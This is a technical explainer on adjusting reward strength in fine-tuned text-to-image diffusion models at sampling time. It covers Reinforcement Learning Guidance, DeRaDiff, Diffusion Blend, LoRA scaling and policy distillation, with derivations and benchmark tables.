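Fine-tuning requires choosing the reward strength λ before training, and trying another value means training again. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024) reports that training takes 32 H100 GPU-hours for each setting of the KL penalty. A setting that works for one model may also be useless for another. A penalty weight of 10 worked well for SDXL but ruined the images of the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1.

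Users who have both the base model and the fine-tuned one can change the reward's strength themselves during sampling. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) call their method for this Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG) in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*.

### Mixing two scores

At each step, RLG calls both models on the same noisy sample and combines their outputs:

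mixed score = (1−w)·base score + w·fine-tuned score.

The user chooses w. At w = 0 the sampler follows the base model, and at w = 1 the fine-tuned model. Values in between weaken the fine-tuning, and values above 1 extrapolate past it. The formula is the same as in classifier-free guidance, with the base model's output in place of the unprompted output and the fine-tuned model's output in place of the prompted one. The formula also works for flow-matching models.

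To see what w does, suppose fine-tuning worked perfectly, so that the fine-tuned model samples from p_base(x)·exp(λ r(x)), up to a constant. A weighted sum of scores is the gradient of a weighted sum of log densities, so at zero noise the mixed score belongs to the density

p_base(x)^(1−w) · [p_base(x)·exp(λ r(x))]^w = p_base(x)·exp(wλ r(x)).

This is the tilted distribution with reward strength wλ. Setting w = 2 therefore targets the model that training with twice the reward strength would have produced, and w = ½ targets the model for half the strength. The user can set w without knowing λ or the reward.

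### Why the result is only approximate

The derivation that equates RLG with changing the KL penalty holds only at zero noise, and nearly all of the sampling run takes place at higher noise levels. The phrase "mathematically equivalent" in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of the paper is therefore too strong. At higher noise levels, the correct term to add is the gradient of log E[exp(wλ r(x_0)) | x_t], but RLG adds w times the gradient of log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t]. Classifier-free guidance has the same mismatch in the order of operations.

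In the running example, with base model N(0,1), reward −(x−1)²/2 and λ = 1, take w = 2 and a noise level where α² = β² = ½. The base score is −x and the fine-tuned score is 0.471 − 1.333x. The mixed score is then 0.943 − 1.667x, while the exact score for λ = 2 is 0.707 − 1.5x. The reward's contribution is a third too large. In general, RLG multiplies the correct added term by

(1 + wλβ²) / (1 + λβ²).

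This factor is 1 when the noise is gone. Early in sampling, when β is close to 1, it is about 1.5 for w = 2 and 0.75 for w = ½. So RLG exaggerates the change in both directions: it pushes too hard when the user asks for more reward and too gently when the user asks for less. Solving the sampler's equations gives the finished distributions:

| w | Correct distribution for strength wλ | RLG, stochastic sampler (η = 1) | RLG, deterministic sampler |
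|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | N(0.33, 0.67) | N(0.29, 0.69) | N(0.28, 0.71) |
| 1 | N(0.50, 0.50) | N(0.50, 0.50) | N(0.50, 0.50) |
| 2 | N(0.67, 0.33) | N(0.75, 0.29) | N(0.81, 0.25) |
| 4 | N(0.80, 0.20) | N(0.94, 0.14) | N(1.11, 0.06) |

Below w = 1, the errors are small. At w = 4, the deterministic sampler overshoots the point of highest reward and keeps less than a third of the variance it should. A user can rely on w to strengthen or weaken the reward, but it acts only approximately as a multiple of λ, and the approximation is less accurate far above 1.

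Jin and colleagues tested the theory on a one-dimensional model whose base distribution has two bumps, with 70% of the samples in the left and 30% in the right. The reward, 0.1x, favors the right bump, and at the strength they trained with, the correct tilt raises the right bump's share to about 70%. For several values of w, the RLG samples closely matched the predicted curves. This is a fairly easy test because the reward is linear. When the base distribution is also a single bell curve, the added term is proportional to λ and RLG is exact at every noise level.

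The paper acknowledges two of these limits in its discussion: mixed scores don't guarantee the right distribution at each noise level, and the formula for wλ assumes that fine-tuning reached the tilted distribution. Basic DDPO doesn't aim at that distribution, and Jin and colleagues note that the GRPO family, which includes Flow-GRPO, has a different optimum. Models trained in these ways may have no λ for w to multiply, so experiments are needed to find out whether the control is useful for them.

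### What happens as w changes

Jin and colleagues applied RLG with 20 sampling steps to public models that other teams had fine-tuned. The three Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rows below describe separate models, each trained for a different goal. Text accuracy measures how closely the lettering in an image matches the words the prompt asked for. File sizes are relative to the base model's JPEG files.

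| Model | Fine-tuning | Measure | w = 0 | w = 1 | Best result above w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | DPO | PickScore | 20.03 | 20.39 | 20.56 (w = 2.4) |
| SDXL | SPO | PickScore | 21.66 | 22.69 | 22.71 (w = 1.2) |
| SD 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 21.75 | 23.29 | 23.59 (w = 2.6) |
| SD 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 64.4% | 93.2% | 94.4% (w = 1.4) |
| SD 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | Text accuracy | 54.3% | 88.6% | 93.0% (w = 2.8) |
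| SD 1.4 | DDPO | File size, trained for small files | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.17 (w = 2.2) |
| SD 1.4 | DDPO | File size, trained for large files | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.43 (w = 1.6) |

Extrapolation improved every model, including those whose training doesn't fit the theory. It also gave small gains in two other tests, one on filling in missing parts of photographs and the other on drawing a particular subject, such as someone's dog, in new settings.

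The size of the gain varies a lot between models. Raising w above 1 increased SD 1.5's PickScore by nearly half as much as fine-tuning had, but increased SDXL's by only 2% as much. One plausible reason is that DPO had changed SD 1.5 only slightly, which left room to continue in the same direction, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Increasing w eventually stops helping. The model trained for large files produced smaller ones at w = 3 than at w = 1.6, and the GenEval score fell slightly between w = 1.4 and w = 1.6. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 model trained on PickScore shows early signs of reward over-optimization. Between w = 1.2 and w = 2.4, its PickScore rose from 23.36 to 23.58, but the share of its images that beat the base model's on ImageReward, which it wasn't trained on, fell from 84% to 78%. These measurements all come from automatic scorers, so they don't show whether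 people would like the extrapolated images more.

Values below 1 are useful when the reward has a side effect. The model trained to render text draws less attractive pictures than its base model:

| w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3% | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5% | 5.28 |
| 0.6 | 83.8% | 5.25 |
| 1.0 | 88.6% | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0% | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 93.0% | 5.00 |

The fine-tuning raised accuracy by 34 points and lowered the aesthetic score by 0.20. Going from w = 1 to w = 2.8 lowers the aesthetic score by another 0.20 but raises accuracy by only 4.4 points. Someone making a poster with a single large word might reasonably choose w = 0.6, while someone who needs a legible paragraph might choose a higher w and accept plainer pictures.

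### Comparison with retrained models

RLG's experiments show that the control works, but they don't show that w = ½ gives the same model as training at half the strength. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *DeRaDiff*. They trained six versions of SDXL with KL penalties from 500 to 10,000, then used the more strongly tuned versions to imitate the more weakly tuned ones. For instance, they set w = 0.4 to imitate a penalty of 5,000 with the model trained at 2,000.

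DeRaDiff is RLG with a stochastic sampler, but it starts from the sampler's steps instead of its scores. Each model draws its next step from a bell curve. DeRaDiff raises the base model's curve to the power 1−w and the fine-tuned model's to the power w, then multiplies them. The two curves have the same variance, so the product is also a bell curve with that variance, centered on the weighted average of the two centers.

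Six models give 15 such pairs. Across these pairs, the imitation's mean PickScore on 500 prompts differed from the retrained model's by 0.036 points on average and 0.11 at most, in the units used above. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the errors are small but not negligible. Matching the mean score also doesn't guarantee that the imitation's images are as varied as the retrained model's.

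Manujith and colleagues report that the method still works when w is moderately above 1, but that larger values produce the kind of artifacts expected from too weak a penalty. They warn that w > 1 can make the combined variance invalid, but that can't cause the artifacts here, because the combined variance is the same for every w when both models share one variance. The excessive push early in sampling and flaws in what the model learned from human preferences are more likely causes.

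### Mixing several rewards

Users may also want to change the balance between rewards, such as how much an image's beauty counts relative to its fit to the prompt. Training a separate model for every balance quickly becomes impractical as the number of rewards grows. If each reward's weight is a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four.

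Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Blend*, train only one model per reward, all from the same base model and with the same λ. The user then picks weights w_1, w_2 and so on that add up to 1, and the sampler follows

w_1·score_1 + w_2·score_2 + …

At zero noise, the argument for RLG applies again, and the mixture's target is the tilted distribution for the combined reward w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + …. At higher noise levels, each model's look-ahead value involves an average of exponentials, so the weighted sum of these values isn't generally the look-ahead value of the combined reward. Cheng and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks as the noise approaches zero and grows with the reward strength.

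The errors can also cancel, as they do in the running example when one reward peaks at 1 and the other at −1, with the same curvature. The added terms are λα(1−αx)/(1+λβ²) and λα(−1−αx)/(1+λβ²). They have the same denominator, so their weighted average is exactly the added term for a reward that peaks at the weighted average of 1 and −1. The match would not be exact if the rewards had different curvatures.

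In the main experiment, the base model was Stable Diffusion 1.5. One reward was ImageReward, used here to measure fit to the prompt, and the other was VILA, a network that rates aesthetic quality. Cheng and colleagues trained on 25 prompts about colored objects and tested on 1,000 similar ones. For three balances, they also trained a separate model directly on the combined reward. The table shows the combined reward, calculated from the reported averages:

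| Method | 20% ImageReward | 50% ImageReward | 80% ImageReward | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.20 | 5.5 |
| Separately trained for each balance | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 11.1 |
| Diffusion Blend, one random model per step | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 5.6 |
| Averaged weights | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Selection with 20 candidates (CoDe) | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 185.3 |
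| Reward gradients | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 121.6 |

Diffusion Blend comes close to the separately trained models at all three balances. CoDe has a slightly higher combined reward at 80% ImageReward, although the paper describes Diffusion Blend as consistently better than the other methods. But CoDe takes about 17 times as long and needs access to both rewards.

Diffusion Blend did much better than averaging weights, even though both methods use the same two fine-tuned models. Weight averaging, called rewarded soup, gives a single network that runs at normal speed, but at the 50% balance it barely improved on the base model for either reward. A network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, and half of each update seems to have had much less than half the effect. The gap between the methods grew with the number of rewards. With four equally weighted rewards, Diffusion Blend improved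 the average reward by 0.41 over the base model, compared with 0.05 for averaged weights.

The method runs every fine-tuned model at every step, so two rewards double the sampling time. The faster version picks one model at random for each step, with probabilities equal to the user's weights. Cheng and colleagues prove that this gives the same distribution of samples when the steps are infinitely small. The random choices then average out to the weighted mixture over many small moves. Real steps are not tiny, but the combined rewards in the table are almost unchanged.

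Choosing randomly between the base and fine-tuned models cannot replace RLG when w is above 1, because the base model's weight would be negative and a probability cannot be negative. When w is between 0 and 1, both weights are valid probabilities, so in principle users could weaken a reward without slowing down the sampler.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a control, with the same formula as RLG, for the strength of a single reward. For w between 0.2 and 2, the average reward it produced was close to that of models retrained for each strength. In some images, setting w above 1 fixed colors that the retrained model had got wrong. Users could adjust both controls at once by choosing the base model's weight so that all the weights add up to 1.

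The evidence that Diffusion Blend matches retrained models comes from small experiments. These used 25 training prompts, partly because training reliably converges with so few. In a larger experiment with 550 GenEval prompts, Diffusion Blend again clearly beat averaged weights, but there were no separately trained models to compare it with. The test on SDXL used a single prompt.

### Scaling the weight update

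There is a cheaper control for developers who fine-tune with a LoRA, the small set of extra weights described in the section on safety. The user multiplies the LoRA by a constant a between 0 and 1 before adding it to the base model:

new weights = base weights + a·LoRA.

The sampler still makes one network call per step. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, reduced over-optimization by changing the reward's strength after training, and found this more effective than stopping training early or adding a KL penalty.

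Jena and colleagues offer an explanation that assumes the training loss is a quadratic bowl near the fine-tuned weights. Under this assumption, adding a penalty of strength c on the distance from the base weights, measured with the bowl's own curvature, moves the lowest point along the straight line toward the base weights, to a = 1/(1+c). Scaling down the LoRA therefore gives the same weights as training again with that penalty. The bowl must extend from the fine-tuned weights to the scaled ones for this to hold, which becomes less plausible as a gets smaller.

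This penalty applies to weights, whereas λ concerns the distribution of images, so the factor a doesn't correspond to a particular λ. Averaged weights also did poorly in the Diffusion Blend tests, which is a reason for caution, though those tests combined two different updates instead of shrinking one. A user can try scaling first because it adds no computation, and switch to RLG if the images at intermediate settings look bad.

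### Using the base model early and the fine-tuned one late

RLG uses the same w throughout the run. Jena and colleagues argue that this sacrifices reward or variety, because early steps settle the broad features of an image, such as the pose and the background, while later steps add detail. A model that has collapsed toward a few compositions therefore loses variety in the early steps.

Annealed Importance Guidance therefore starts with the base model's score and gradually shifts to the fine-tuned model's. The user can adjust how quickly the shift happens. When prompted for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, a version of SDXL fine-tuned with DRaFT on PickScore drew nearly the same pose and background every time. With this method, the poses and backgrounds varied again while the images kept much of their polish. In a user study, people found the annealed images more diverse and better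 in quality than the DRaFT model's.

Annealed mixing doesn't target the tilted distribution for any particular λ. Because it leaves the reward out of the early steps, it doesn't make high-reward compositions more common, as the tilted distribution would. This suits a reward for style, since almost any composition can be drawn in a polished way. It is much less suitable for a layout reward, because once the base model has put an object on the wrong side of the picture, the fine-tuned model probably can't move it.

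### Training a guided sampler into the weights

Conversely, developers may want to replace a slow sampler of adjustable strength with a fast model of fixed strength. Uehara and colleagues describe how to do this with policy distillation, a technique from reinforcement learning. The guided sampler is the teacher, and the student, a copy of the base model, learns to take the same steps without guidance. The teacher can use any kind of guidance, including selection among partial samples.

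The loss compares the two models' next steps from the same noisy sample and adds up the differences over all noise levels:

loss = Σ E[ KL(teacher's next step from x_t ‖ student's next step from x_t) ].

For a teacher that uses reward gradients, both steps are draws from bell curves with the same variance. The KL divergence between two such curves is the squared distance between their centers, divided by twice the variance. So, apart from a weight for each noise level, the developer minimizes

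‖student's score(x_t) − base score(x_t) − guidance term(x_t)‖².

Erased Stable Diffusion is an example of this kind of training.

A teacher that selects among candidates has no guidance term for the student to copy, so the developer can instead record which next steps the teacher kept and train the student to make them more probable. Here, the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. With the teacher first, as above, the loss is large if the student rarely takes a step that the teacher often takes, so the student tends to cover all of the teacher's options. With the order reversed, the loss is large if the student often takes steps that the teacher would avoid, so the student tends to concentrate on a few steps that the teacher often takes. Uehara and colleagues suggest the reversed order when high reward matters more than variety. For two bell curves with equal variance,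 both orders give the same value.

### Choosing the training samples

The developer also has to decide which noisy samples x_t to train on, because the student is only likely to be accurate near those. Uehara and colleagues discuss these sources:

- **The teacher's runs.** These pass through the regions that a perfect student would visit. But an imperfect student drifts away from them, and may then reach samples it has never seen in training and make larger mistakes.
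- **The student's own runs.** The teacher shows what it would have done from wherever the student ended up, so the student learns to recover from its errors. Erased Stable Diffusion trains this way.
- **Finished samples with fresh noise added.** The developer takes images from the original training data or from earlier guided runs and noises them to any level in a single step. This is much cheaper than running a sampler from pure noise.

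Developers can combine these, for example by starting with noised images and adding the student's own runs later.

### What distillation gains and loses

The student samples at the base model's speed. If the teacher used diffusion posterior sampling on the smaller FLUX.2-klein model, a successful student would be about 4.5 times as fast as the teacher. As with other fine-tuning, training the student saves compute overall only if the developer generates enough samples with it. Developers can then reduce the number of sampling steps through further distillation, using techniques they already apply to diffusion models without rewards.

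Uehara and colleagues also consider guidance easier to get right than reinforcement learning, especially for molecules, where rewards are often rugged. Guidance improves one sample at a time, while reinforcement learning has to change the model that generates all of them. With distillation, the guided sampler searches for high-reward samples, and the network only has to learn to imitate them.

A student model trained to imitate a teacher also learns the teacher's errors. If the teacher uses the shortcut of scoring the predicted clean sample, even a perfect student will reproduce the resulting bias, and its outputs will still depend on the choice of sampler. In theory, Adjoint Matching avoids this by correcting its target as the model changes.

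If a developer distills a guided sampler, applies the same guidance to the student, and distills again, the second student's target strength is 2λ relative to the original base model, even with exact guidance. The third student's target is 3λ, and so on. To keep the target at λ, the developer has to build every teacher from the original base score.

The main drawback of distillation is that the student has one reward at one strength, whereas a user of the guided sampler could change λ, swap the reward or turn it off. If the developer also provides the base model, RLG restores control over the strength but needs a second network call per step. Distillation can also put a mixture that users have settled on into a single model. In the first version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) named the memory needed to hold several models as a limitation of Diffusion Blend, and suggested distillation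 as one way to reduce it.

### Who has to cooperate

RLG requires the developer to release both the base model and the fine-tuned one, or to fine-tune a model that is already public. A LoRA published as a separate file meets this requirement, since it only works with its base model. The two models must also share basic conventions, such as the compressed image format and the noise levels, so a version of SDXL can't be combined with a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

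Users need a sampler that calls both models and combines their outputs. With classifier-free guidance, each model needs a prompted and an unprompted call, which makes four calls per step instead of two. Changing w requires no gradients, further training or access to the reward. The reward owner can therefore keep the scorer private and doesn't need to be involved after training. However, releasing both models lets others recover an approximation of the reward.

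Diffusion Blend extends this to reward owners who don't trust each other. Two companies could each fine-tune the same public protein model, one using a private predictor of binding affinity and the other a private predictor of stability. A user could then mix the two models without either company seeing the other's predictor. The companies would have to agree on the base model and on a common scale for their rewards. Without a common scale, equal weights would let one reward dominate.

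A company that hosts its own models can offer w as a slider and limit its range without releasing any weights, but a developer who publishes both the base and fine-tuned models can't limit w. Users can then undo safety fine-tuning by setting w = 0, or steer toward whatever the reward penalized by making w negative. Publishing only the fine-tuned model prevents this if the base model isn't already public, but it also stops users from adjusting w for harmless reasons.
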